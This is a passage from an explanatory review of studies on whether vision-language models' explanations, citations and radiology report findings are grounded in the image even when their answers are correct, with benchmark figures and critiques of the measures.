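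Uppaal and colleagues' figures show a clear association between accuracy and groundedness, although they write on their website that the two "diverge sharply". A wrong answer was nearly five times as likely as a right one to come with an ungrounded chain, and the correlation between the two kinds of error is about 0.38. Still, nearly half of the ungrounded chains (7.8 of 16.6) ended in the right answer, and more than half of the wrong answers had a grounded chain. Accuracy is therefore not a reliable measure of groundedness, but a false step in the chain is at least a warning that the answer may be wrong.

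The association has at least two possible explanations. A model that miscounts the objects in a picture may then give the wrong total, in which case the false step caused the wrong answer. Alternatively, a blurred or crowded picture may be hard both to describe and to answer questions about, even if the model never uses its own description. The table can't distinguish between these explanations. Correcting a single false step and letting the model continue would be a better test.

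False steps also seem to cluster in the same chains. Only 16.6% of the chains were ungrounded, which presumably means they had at least one false step. With just over three perception steps per chain and 13.4% of steps false, as on MMEvalPro, about 38% of chains would contain a false step if errors were independent. The 16.6% figure implies an average of two to three false steps per ungrounded chain. This estimate is rough because it combines results from samples that may differ.

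### Charts: correct answers with unsupported claims

Charts produce a much higher rate. The answer to a question about a chart is often a single number or name, but an explanation may mention the axes, several values and a trend, all of which can be wrong without changing the answer. Dahiya and Saini, in *Beyond Answer Correctness*, describe the problem with sets. R_QA is the set of responses that give the right answer. For a chart with visual evidence E, R_F(E) is the set of responses that make only claims the evidence supports. The hallucination region is everything in the first set that is not in the second:

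H(E) = R_QA \ R_F(E)

Suppose a bar chart shows a company's sales, and the question is which year had the highest. A model correctly answers 2021 and explains that sales rose from 40 million in 2020. If the bar for 2020 is at 44 million, the model has misread the chart and the response belongs to H(E). The response also belongs there if the model reads every bar correctly but adds that the company opened new shops in 2021, which the chart doesn't show. A response that names the wrong year is outside H(E), however bad its explanation is.

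Dahiya and Saini tested a vision-language model on 200 chart questions from ChartQA-Pro. Its answers were nearly all correct, but 87.1% of the correct responses contained at least one unsupported claim. With about 200 responses, chance variation alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 92%. They then trained the model in stages, first to read charts competently and then to limit its explanations to what the chart supports, and the rate fell to 35.7%.

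The two studies counted different things, so their results don't show that models invent evidence nine times as often for charts as for photographs. In the study of reasoning chains, the judge flagged sentences that misrepresent or contradict the image, while Dahiya and Saini counted claims that the chart doesn't support. The claim about new shops would therefore count even if it were true. The studies also used different models and questions, and chart explanations tend to contain many numbers, any of which could be wrong.

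Shorter explanations could account for much of the improvement. If every explanation made eight claims and errors were independent, a rate of 87.1% per explanation would mean that about 23% of claims were unsupported, and the rate after training would mean that about 5% were. But if the model had only learned to make two claims instead of eight, with 23% of them still unsupported, the rate per explanation would fall to about 40%. Shorter explanations may still be good for users, provided that the remaining claims are the ones that justify the answer.

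The model answered almost every question correctly, so the test also includes too few wrong answers to show whether unsupported claims are more common when the answer is wrong, as they were for the reasoning chains.

### Right answers with the wrong citation

A reader can check a claim about a chart by looking at the chart, but checking a claim about a 40-page contract takes much longer unless the answer includes the location of the evidence. *CiteVQA* (2026), by Ma, Li and colleagues, tests whether models can provide that location, using 1,897 questions about 711 English and Chinese PDF documents. The model is given the pages and must answer each question and provide the page number and coordinates of a box around each piece of evidence. Each box should enclose one complete element, such as a paragraph, table or figure.

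Software and AI models built most of the benchmark. They extracted evidence from the documents, wrote questions about it and discarded any question that a large VLM could answer without the document. They then hid one element at a time and asked a strong model the question again. If the model could no longer answer correctly, the hidden element counted as crucial evidence. Every remaining question has at least one crucial element, so in principle a model can't answer it from another part of the document that repeats the same information.

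The strict score, which Ma and colleagues call Strict Attributed Accuracy, gives a response either 1 or 0. It depends on three measurements:

- A judge model marks the answer from 0 to 5.
- The judge also marks the cited evidence from 0 to 5 for how well it supports the answer.
- Software calculates recall, the share of crucial elements that the model's boxes locate. A box locates an element if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together.

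The response scores 1 if the judge gives the answer at least 4 and the evidence has either a mark of at least 4 or a recall of at least 0.6. The rule for boxes is fairly lenient, since a box of exactly the right size can be too low by a third of its height and still pass. Evidence can pass on the judge's mark alone because a model may cite a passage that supports the answer but isn't on the list of crucial elements.

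Ma and colleagues tested 20 models, all of which have newer successors or competitors. These are the results for six of them.

| Model | Average answer mark (out of 100) | Crucial pages cited (%) | Crucial elements located (%) | Strict score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 87.9 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 91.8 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
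| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 57.8 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 31.1 | 1.0 | 7.5 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest average mark for its answers but was 17 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on the strict score. Qwen3.6-Plus answered about as well as either but rarely cited the right element.

The answer mark is an average of marks from 0 to 5, rescaled to 100, and not the percentage of answers that were correct, so subtracting the strict score from it doesn't give the share of answers with bad citations. GPT-5.4's average was about 4.36 out of 5. If all marks were whole numbers, between 68% and 100% of its answers could have earned the 4 or 5 that counts as correct. With a strict score of 59%, between 13% and 41% of its correct answers therefore lacked adequate evidence. The same calculation gives 0% to 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and roughly 73% to 83% for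 Qwen3.6-Plus.

Ma and colleagues sorted the responses that failed the strict test and found that an imprecise box around the right element explained only 1% to 5% of failures, depending on the model. Between 35% and 52% had a correct answer with evidence from the wrong page or the wrong element. However, the "wrong page" category also includes correct answers with no box at all, and a missing citation can't mislead a reader the way a false one can.

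The comparison between models is also a little unfair, because the Gemini models received the original PDF files, while most of the open models received pages that the software had shrunk to fit their limits. When the researchers halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer mark fell from 72.3 to 66.8 and its strict score fell further, from 22.5 to 11.8. A model can evidently lose much of its ability to point at evidence while still reading well enough to answer.

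### How a wrong citation differs from an invented observation

One benchmark question is about the hourly rates for two jobs if a contract runs for all five of its optional extra years. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly, starting with $170 for the technical lead in the first extra year. It also correctly named the "Contract Optional Years" table in Appendix A as the source. But its box enclosed a different pricing table, in which the corresponding rate is $145.

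Nothing in this explanation is invented. The contract contains the rates, the table that GPT-5.4 named and the table it pointed to, but the link between the claim and its source is wrong. By contrast, a better citation would not have fixed Gemini 2.5 Pro's claim about Cyrillic lettering on the Ukrainian bus stop.

GPT-5.4's citation was almost certainly unfaithful, though, because it pointed to a table the model hadn't used. The model could not have guessed ten hourly rates, and the table in the box lists different ones, so it must have read the right table. A reader who checked the box would see different figures and might reject the correct answer.

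Ma and colleagues call failures of this kind "attribution hallucination". The name makes them sound more like inventions than they are, and adding their rate to the rates for false descriptions would combine two different faults. Some cases are closer to invention. In another example, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly, but some of the boxes it drew to mark its evidence enclosed blank paper, although the evidence was elsewhere in the document.

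### Coordinates and quotations

The contract example raises the possibility that models can find the evidence but are bad at giving its coordinates. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) tested this with six open models on 719 of CiteVQA's questions. Each model answered the questions twice, first giving coordinates for its evidence, as in the original benchmark, and then quoting the evidence word for word. Separate software searched the document for the paragraph, table or figure that best matched each quotation.

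This study does report a rate among correct answers, namely the share of answers marked 4 or 5 that fail the strict test.

| Model | Correct answers without adequate evidence, using coordinates (%) | Correct answers without adequate evidence, using quotations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 92.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.3 | 65.4 |
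| Gemma 4 31B | 87.1 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.1 | 40.5 |

Answer quality barely changed for five of the six models. Liu and colleagues conclude that the failure with coordinates is largely due to the output format. They note that Gemini 3.1 Pro does well with coordinates, so models can learn the format, but the open models seem not to have been trained for it.

Some of these failures are again missing citations. Qwen3-VL-30B produced a usable box in only 33.1% of its responses, so most of its 92% were probably answers with no box. Liu and colleagues read those responses and found that the model had usually described the location in words, by giving a page number, section title or table name. The scoring software could not follow those directions, though a person could have. Qwen3.5-9B had a similar problem with quotations, giving usable ones in only 49.2% of its responses.

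Only part of the improvement from quotations comes from the models. In one control test, the researchers ignored the quotations and had the software search for passages that matched the question and the model's answer. For three of the six models, this search found more of the crucial evidence than the quotations did. Such a search can find good support for a correct answer without any information about where the model looked. The resulting citation may be well grounded and useful to a reader, but it isn't a faithful report of what the model read.

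Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B to quote better evidence, and the share of its correct answers that lacked adequate evidence fell from 41.2% to 28.4%. The trained model cited 4.6 passages per response, up from 2.1, but a smaller proportion of them matched the benchmark's list of evidence. When the researchers cut its citations back to the old number, it found no more of the crucial evidence than it had before training. A judge model rated the extra passages as relevant on the whole, but a reader would have more to check.

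Using quotations instead of coordinates also adds a risk, because a model can make up a quotation. The search software always returns some passage from the document, even if the quotation appears nowhere in it. An invented quotation would therefore lead the reader to a real paragraph on a related subject, and would count as a success if that paragraph happened to support the answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the software could return no location when the match is poor.

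## Medical image questions: correct diagnoses with wrong descriptions

Checking whether a scan contains a lesion usually takes a doctor, while almost anyone can check a photograph for a bus stop. Studies of medical explanations therefore tend either to be small or to use a less direct test instead of a doctor.

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from the Image Challenge, an online quiz from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They prompted it to describe the image, then recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason its way to an answer. Nine physicians from different specialties answered the questions in their own fields and then graded each part of GPT-4V's explanations.

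GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians scored 77.8% without looking anything up, and this difference could be due to chance. They scored 95.2% when they could consult other sources. The physicians found flaws in more than a third of the explanations GPT-4V gave for its correct answers.

| Part of the explanation | Correct answers with a flaw in this part (%) | Approximate number out of 169 |
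|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | 27.2 | 46 |
| Medical knowledge | 8.9 | 15 |
| Reasoning | 12.4 | 21 |
| At least one part | 35.5 | 60 |

Much better models have replaced GPT-4V, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest. The more lasting result is that the image description was the weakest part of the model's explanations, even when the diagnosis was right.

### The syphilis case and the grading scale

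One quiz question showed malignant syphilis, a rare and severe form of the disease. GPT-4V chose the right diagnosis and gave several pieces of evidence for it, but it failed to recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, had the same cause. This was a misreading if it attributed the lesions to different diseases, or an omission if it described each one accurately but never connected them. Either way, it did not invent anything, because both lesions are in the picture.

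The grading scale doesn't separate these faults. A description was "correct" only if it identified every key visual element, "partially correct" if it missed details or had small inaccuracies, and "incorrect" if it missed a key element, misinterpreted the image or described something that wasn't there. The 27.2% is therefore an upper limit on how often GPT-4V invented something in its description when its answer was right, assuming the physicians caught every invention.

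The physicians may have missed some flaws. Across the nine specialties, those who answered fewer questions correctly also tended to find fewer flaws, even though they had the official explanations. Jin and colleagues also had additional physicians grade the 34 internal medicine cases. Agreement on the image descriptions was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It was higher for medical knowledge and reasoning.

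Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a newer definition in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They count a clinical statement as a hallucination if the image contradicts it or gives it too little support, but they exclude findings that the model left out and statements that nobody could check from the image alone. GPT-4V's failure to connect the two lesions would not count unless the model had written something false about them. The definition still groups misreadings with inventions.

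### Minimum rates from ClinHallu

*ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model instead of physicians, which made it possible to test 11 VLMs on 7,031 medical questions. Each VLM described the image, recalled medical knowledge and reasoned to an answer. The judge then compared the description with a reference description from another VLM.

The published error rates cover all answers, right and wrong. However, if a model's accuracy and its rate of faulty descriptions add up to more than 100%, some of its correct answers must have come with faulty descriptions:

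Minimum rate among correct answers = (accuracy + rate of faulty descriptions − 100%) ÷ accuracy

These results are for five models on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images. The maximum share of correct answers with faulty descriptions is the rate of faulty descriptions divided by accuracy, which assumes that every faulty description came with a correct answer.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Faulty descriptions (%) | Correct answers with a faulty description (%) |
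|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.5 | 22.9 | 7 to 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.4 | 32.3 | 16 to 40 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.6 | 47.8 | 34 to 61 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 74.2 | 44.5 | 25 to 60 |
| MedGemma-4B | 71.8 | 38.0 | 14 to 53 |

By this measure, at least a third of Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers came with a faulty description. But the measure depends on the references, which the researchers kept if they were complete and supported the right answer. A reference that described an invented lesion could pass that test if the lesion pointed to the right diagnosis. The judge might then mark an accurate description as faulty because it disagreed with the reference.

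### Three measures based on swapped images

Another approach is to change the image and see what happens to the answer. An image swap replaces the image with a different one, while image removal deletes it or replaces it with a blank one.

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and two versions given extra training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each correct answer. One of these two versions was trained on about 23,000 medical questions without images, and the other on medical questions with images. The researchers took 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks and asked each question with the right image, with a plain grey square and with a random image from the same benchmark.

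They used three main measures:

Visual Reliance Score = accuracy with the right image − accuracy with a swapped image

Image Sensitivity = (answers that change when the image is swapped) ÷ (all answers)

Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate = (responses that make a visual claim and keep the same answer after the swap) ÷ (all responses)

Software identifies visual claims by words such as "shows", "left" or "irregular", and ignores phrases that repeat the question. It doesn't check whether the claims are true.

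One question, "Is the liver normal?", belonged with a CT scan of the abdomen. Shown that scan, both models with extra training answered that the liver was normal. The researchers then swapped the scan for a chest X-ray. The model trained with images replied that a chest X-ray is the wrong kind of image for judging the liver and that it could not tell. The model trained on text also noted that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but still described a liver of normal size and shape with no abnormal density. If "normal" is the right answer for the CT scan, the two models score as follows.

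| | Trained with images | Trained on text |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with the CT scan | Normal | Normal |
| Answer with the chest X-ray | Cannot tell | Normal |
| Visual Reliance Score for this question | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Counts towards Image Sensitivity | Yes | No |
| Counts towards the Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate | No | Yes |

Older models usually missed mismatches between clinical text and images. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) tested this by pairing clinical text with images that did not belong to it. Claude 3.5 detected 35.0% of the mismatches, and GPT-4o detected 8.8%.

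Averaged over the four benchmarks, the three versions of Qwen scored as follows.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Visual Reliance Score | Image Sensitivity (%) | Responses with a visual claim (%) | Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5 | 0.127 | 48.2 | 68 | 38 |
| Trained on text | 56.2 | 0.105 | 50.0 | 74 | 40 |
| Trained with images | 58.8 | 0.100 | 39.8 | 70 | 43 |

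Zafar and colleagues conclude that training with images improved accuracy while making the model less dependent on the image. The fall in Image Sensitivity from 48.2% to 39.8% is probably real, but with 400 questions, the differences in accuracy and in the Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate could easily be due to chance. On PathVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, the model trained on text scored 65% with swapped images and 56% with the right ones, but this difference could also easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero.

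The measures can also disagree. On VQA-RAD, training with images lowered Image Sensitivity from 43% to 29% but raised the Visual Reliance Score from 0.09 to 0.17. If every changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the original model would have lost 26 correct answers out of 100 after the swap and gained 17, while the trained model would have lost 23 and gained 6. The trained model changed its answer less often, but a larger share of its changes were for the worse, as they should be when the image is wrong. Zafar and colleagues suggest that it had learned better shortcuts from text, but it may equally have become better at using images on the questions where it used them.

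### What follows from an unchanged answer

If a model gives the same answer after an image swap, it didn't need the original image to reach that answer, but its description of that image may still be true. In the liver example, everything the text-trained model wrote about the CT scan could be true, yet the response counts as "hallucinated visual reasoning". If a model reported a lesion that isn't there, its response would not be counted as long as its answer changed with the image. The rate therefore measures whether an explanation is faithful, not whether it is grounded.

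Swapping the image is also an imperfect test of faithfulness, because the right answer may be the same for both images. If one normal liver scan replaces another, a model that examined both carefully would answer "normal" twice. On yes-or-no questions whose answers are evenly split, a model that relied entirely on the image would keep its answer after about half of the swaps. The paper's claim that 60.2% of the image-trained model's answers "ignore image content entirely" is therefore too strong.

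*When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, Cohere Labs Community's summary for general readers, describes 38% to 43% of the models' visual claims as hallucinated, but those figures are shares of all responses. Among responses with a visual claim, the answer stayed the same 53% to 61% of the time. Neither range measures the share of visual claims that were false.

The text-trained model's response to the chest X-ray is a better example of invention, because the model described the density of an organ that the picture barely shows. But this description did not affect the rate, which is based only on the visual claims a model makes about the right image.

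In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) chose the replacement images themselves to avoid the problem of matching answers. They replaced the pictures in 40 Image Challenge questions with pictures of diseases listed among the wrong options, so the original answers were no longer correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. In one example, it correctly identified dermatomyositis, a disease of the skin and muscles, in the original picture. It also identified two of the three replacement diseases, but it answered "dermatomyositis" again when the new picture showed porphyria.

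Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that models memorise which image goes with which answer, though they acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have been harder. But 51.7% is far above the 20% expected from guessing, so GPT-5 must have used the new image to answer many of the questions.

### The manual audit in *The Illusion of Readiness*

Gu and colleagues also read models' explanations by hand, checking whether they were factually correct, matched the image and supported the answer. They found correct answers with false justifications, some of which described features that were not in the image. When a model misread an image at the start, its later reasoning often made the error worse. Other explanations went through the image region by region in orderly steps that did not lead to the answer.

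The audit confirms that models newer than GPT-4V can also give a correct answer with invented evidence, but it does not report how often this happens. In some of its examples, the model invented evidence without being given an image, which is a different failure from misdescribing a scan. GPT-5 wrote some of the paper's sample explanations after it had already answered, which makes them rationalisations.

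### Blank images in an Italian medical exam

In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) selected 60 questions from an Italian state exam for doctors, each of which explicitly requires an image. They asked four models each question ten times with the right image and ten times with a blank one.

| Model | Accuracy with the right image (%) | Accuracy with a blank image (%) |
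|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 55.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8 | 77.2 |

Three of the models lost fewer than nine points, so most of these questions evidently didn't require the image. Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's larger drop as the strongest evidence of visual grounding, though they note that it was largely due to refusals to answer. A refusal shows that the model detected the blank image, but not how thoroughly it analyzes a real scan.

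Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly diagnosed an epidural haematoma, a bleed between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, from a CT scan. It gave the same diagnosis when the scan was replaced with a blank image, and still reported a bright, lens-shaped collection of blood on the right side of the head. Epidural haematomas typically look like that, so the diagnosis alone was enough to suggest the description, much as the species name suggested the woodpecker's red spot. GPT-5 mini also correctly diagnosed a complete heart block from a blank image in place of a heart trace, and listed the abnormal rhythms that would justify the diagnosis.

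These are clear inventions in support of correct answers, but Felizzi and colleagues describe them without counting them. These examples also don't prove that Claude invented anything when it had the real scan. In that case, its description may have been accurate, and it may have used what it described. But Claude could write a convincing description with or without the real scan, so a detailed description is weak evidence that it used the scan.

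### Rare anatomy: the right answer for the wrong reason

A textbook description is more likely to be false when the patient's anatomy is unusual. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 VLMs on 100 images of rare anatomy, such as hands with extra fingers and kidneys fused into one, and 100 comparable images of typical anatomy. The questions were simple, such as how many fingers a hand has. The models' average accuracy was 71% for typical anatomy and 28% for rare anatomy. Three medical students averaged 83% on the rare cases.

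In a side test, the researchers asked ten of the models whether they could see anything atypical in each image and, if so, what it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 images of rare anatomy, but its justification named the actual variant in only 34.1% of those cases, and no other model did better.

The other 66% of justifications were not necessarily inventions. The judge model, GPT-5, was told which variant the image contained and checked only whether the justification described it, so a justification could fail by citing a different abnormality that really was in the image. The correct answers are also weak evidence of good judgement. A model that always answered "yes" would have been right about every image of rare anatomy, and most of the models answered "yes" for most of the typical images too.

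Mayer and colleagues then wrote clinical questions about 70 of the images, each with two options. For one question, models had to decide from a pregnancy ultrasound whether a single resuscitation team would be enough for a premature delivery. Twins or triplets need more than one team. GPT-5 was right in 88.6% of the cases with rare anatomy but only 22.9% of those with typical anatomy, since it tended to choose the more cautious option whatever the image showed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick also did better on the rare cases.

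When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found several cases in which a model had invented findings to justify the cautious option. That option was correct for rare anatomy but wrong for typical anatomy, so inventing findings in this way could lead to a correct answer for one patient and a wrong answer for another.

### A birthmark that became a bruise

*Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in three models from the autumn of 2026. In one test, GPT-6 Astra correctly described a port-wine stain, a harmless birthmark, in a photograph, but described it as bruising when the researchers added a chest X-ray that suggested an injury.

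The full test used 40 real chest X-rays, each suggesting a particular disease. For each X-ray, an image generator made two photographs of the same imaginary patient. The matched photograph showed an outward sign of the disease, such as the crusted blisters of chickenpox, while the mismatched one showed something similar-looking that did not indicate the disease, such as acne. A judge model compared each description with the known contents of the photograph and counted false signs of disease.

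| Model | Mismatched photographs with a false sign of disease, shown alone (%) | The same photographs, shown with the X-ray (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0 | 45.0 |

The increases for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are statistically significant, but the one for Gemini 4 Argon could be due to chance. The rates are high partly because the researchers chose harmless features that resembled signs of disease. These rates are weak evidence of how often the models would make such errors with ordinary patients.

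Many of the errors are misreadings. The birthmark error is one, because the mark is in the photograph. Other errors are closer to inventions. For example, when Claude Fable 5.1 saw only a photograph of a hand, it reported no clubbing (a swelling of the fingertips that can accompany lung disease), but it reported early clubbing after the researchers added an X-ray that suggested cystic fibrosis.

The output order may have contributed to this. The prompt required the models to describe the X-ray first, then the photograph, and finally what the two might suggest, so each model already had its own description of the X-ray in its input when it wrote about the photograph.

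Banerjee and colleagues did not score the diagnoses, because a mismatched pair of images could fit several, so their test doesn't show how often correct diagnoses came with false descriptions. But a model could diagnose a chest condition correctly from the X-ray and then claim that the photograph shows a confirming sign when it doesn't. A doctor who believed the description would think both images supported the diagnosis when only the X-ray did.

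The X-ray made the descriptions of matched photographs more accurate. Claude Fable 5.1 missed a sign of disease in 27.5% of these photographs when it saw them alone, and in 12.5% when it also had the X-ray. It may have looked at the photograph more carefully because of the X-ray, or it may have reported what the X-ray led it to expect, which happened to be there. In the second case, the description would be grounded but not faithful, and comparing it with the photograph would not distinguish the two cases.

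## Radiology reports: findings and comparisons the scan does not support

A radiologist's report has two main parts. The findings section goes through the anatomy and records what the scan shows, both normal and abnormal. The impression gives a short interpretation for the doctor who ordered the scan. The impression is much like an answer and the findings are the evidence for it, so a report can have a correct impression but include false findings. For example, a draft might correctly conclude that a patient has pneumonia but also list a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) that isn't there.

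However, the impression in a generated report was not necessarily based on its findings. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the two sections as separate tasks, and the input for each impression did not include a findings section for the same scan.

### Comparisons with scans the model never received

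Radiologists usually compare a new scan with the patient's earlier ones, so their reports often use words like "unchanged" and "worsening". Models use these words even when given only one image. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "There has been interval increase in right-sided opacity", where "interval" means since the last scan.

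The claim that the opacity has grown is clearly invented evidence, because nothing in the input could support it. It may be true, if the patient had an earlier scan and the opacity has grown since, but the model had no earlier scan to compare. The claim is also certainly unfaithful, like Gemini's claim to have searched Google Maps, because no comparison took place. Such phrases can also hide information. Banerjee and colleagues point out that "cardiac size is unchanged" doesn't tell the reader whether the heart is enlarged.

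Models learn from their training data to refer to earlier scans. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched about 227,000 reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, for 18 keywords that suggest an earlier scan, and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. This slightly overestimates how many reports refer to an earlier scan, because "change" also appears in phrases like "emphysematous changes", which describe lung damage rather than a difference over time.

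One of the reports that Kang and colleagues reproduce describes a pneumothorax (air around the lung) as "new from prior exam". The radiologist had the earlier X-ray, but a model trained on the new X-ray alone does not. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the radiologist's words. Since the image doesn't show whether the pneumothorax is new, the model can only learn a language prior, meaning how often radiologists call such a finding "new" or "stable", and use those words at the same rates.

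### Attempts to remove the comparisons

Ramesh and colleagues tried to fix the training data. They trained a small language model to mark words that refer to earlier scans, deleted those words from the reports and retrained an existing report system. The number of keywords referring to earlier scans in the training reports fell by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. A radiologist and two medical students removed the comparisons from a set of reference reports, and the retrained system scored slightly higher against these. Ramesh and colleagues show examples of generated reports with fewer invented comparisons but don't count the invented comparisons.

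*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found that 43.0% of its model's reports referred to earlier scans. The researchers deleted every training sentence with such a reference and retrained the model from scratch. This cut the references by 99.8% and lowered a score for clinical accuracy by 4.0%. They used the same pattern-matching software to find the sentences to delete and to count the remaining references, so they would have missed any with unusual phrasing both times.

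Banerjee and colleagues further trained an existing model on nearly 20,000 reports that GPT-4 had edited to remove comparisons, but the model did not mention earlier scans less often. By a keyword count, 51.6% of its reports mentioned one before this training and 56.0% did afterwards. GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references, and the model had already learned from the original reports to mention earlier scans. Either fact could explain why further training failed when retraining from the start had worked.

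Direct preference optimisation worked better. It trains the model on two versions of the same report, one with comparisons and one without, and teaches it to raise the probability of the second relative to the first. Three variants lowered the rate to between 21% and 27%. The variant with the lowest rate may have become less accurate in other ways. In a blind check of 33 cases, experts found a clinically significant error in 85% of its reports, compared with 64% for the original model, though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

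Kang and colleagues kept the comparisons and supplied the missing information instead. They trained one version of MedGemma-4B, a small medical VLM, on single images, and another on images together with the patient's history and any earlier scans and reports. They then tested both without the extra material. Comparison words appeared in 22.9% of the first version's findings sections and 10.7% of the second's, and in 43.8% and 25.8% of their impressions. The word list included "increased" and "developing", which can describe a single image, so the true rates are probably lower. Even so, many impressions that name the right disease may contain an invented comparison.

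Mentioning an earlier scan without supplying it seems to make a model's statements about change less accurate. In *CCD* (2025), researchers added the "comparison" section of the radiologist's report, which refers to earlier scans, to the model's prompt, and a score for the accuracy of these statements fell from 13.7 to 10.1. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (2026) proposes adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes to make comparison words less likely, which requires no retraining.

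### How report checkers count false findings

Most automatic checkers use a judge model to compare a generated report with the radiologist's report on the same scan. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a judge to count the findings on which the two reports agree and six types of error:

- a finding that is not in the radiologist's report
- a missing finding
- a finding in the wrong place
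- a finding with the wrong severity
- a comparison that is not in the radiologist's report
- a missing comparison

The judge also decides whether each error is clinically significant, and only significant errors affect the score:

GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + significant errors)

RadFact, which Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, introduced together with a report-writing model of that name, works sentence by sentence:

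Logical precision = (generated sentences that the radiologist's report supports) ÷ (all generated sentences)

Logical recall is the same calculation in the other direction.

Suppose a radiologist writes, "Small left pleural effusion. The heart is enlarged." A model that has only the current X-ray writes, "Small left pleural effusion, increased since the prior scan. The heart is enlarged." The heart sentence is correct by either method, so the scores depend on the effusion sentence.

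- **GREEN:** The effusion is a match, and the comparison is an error because the radiologist's report doesn't contain it. With the heart, there are two matches. The score is 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 0.67, if the judge considers the error significant, and 2 ÷ 2, or 1, if not.
- **RadFact:** The radiologist's report doesn't support the whole sentence, so precision is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. Recall is 100%.
- **A radiologist's count:** In ReXVal, a public dataset in which six radiologists marked errors in 200 reports, the categories are the same as GREEN's. A radiologist would record one error and decide whether it was significant.

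If the radiologist had an earlier scan and also wrote that the effusion had increased, the model's comparison is still invented but matches the reference and gets full marks. A model that correctly left it out would lose marks for a missing comparison.

This happens because the checkers, like GeoRC's judge, see only the two texts. Bannur and colleagues found that the radiologist's report confirmed only 52.9% of MAIRA-2's sentences on MIMIC-CXR, but for the same reason, the other sentences weren't necessarily false.

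A model can also have high precision and still report many false findings, because reports contain many routine sentences such as "No pneumothorax". MAIRA-2 can draw a box around each abnormality it reports, and Bannur and colleagues call such a finding "grounded" whether or not it is real. On one set of X-rays, the radiologists' reports supported more than 70% of all the model's sentences. Of the sentences with a box, 33.5% were both supported and in the right place. Of the supported sentences with a box, 68.8% were in the right place. The reports therefore supported only about 49% of the sentences with a box (33.5 / 68.8), so about half of the abnormalities the model pointed to were not in the radiologist's report, at least as the model described them.

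*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado et al., 2026) tested how well several checkers agree with radiologists, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On the ReXVal reports, the checker GREEN scored 0.62, but counting the words in each generated report scored 0.59. On a larger set of reports, the word count scored 0.24 and GREEN scored 0.19.

Their own checker, RadMatch, scored 0.79 and 0.52 on the same two sets. It splits both reports into single findings, matches them and compares details such as side, size and change over time. Radiologists who reviewed its decisions on 60 cases confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but they agreed with only 75 of the 100 "significant" labels it had assigned. Radiologists also disagree with each other about significance. On a set of CT reports, their agreement was 0.69 for the total number of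 errors and 0.40 for the number of significant ones.

### Error rates in current systems

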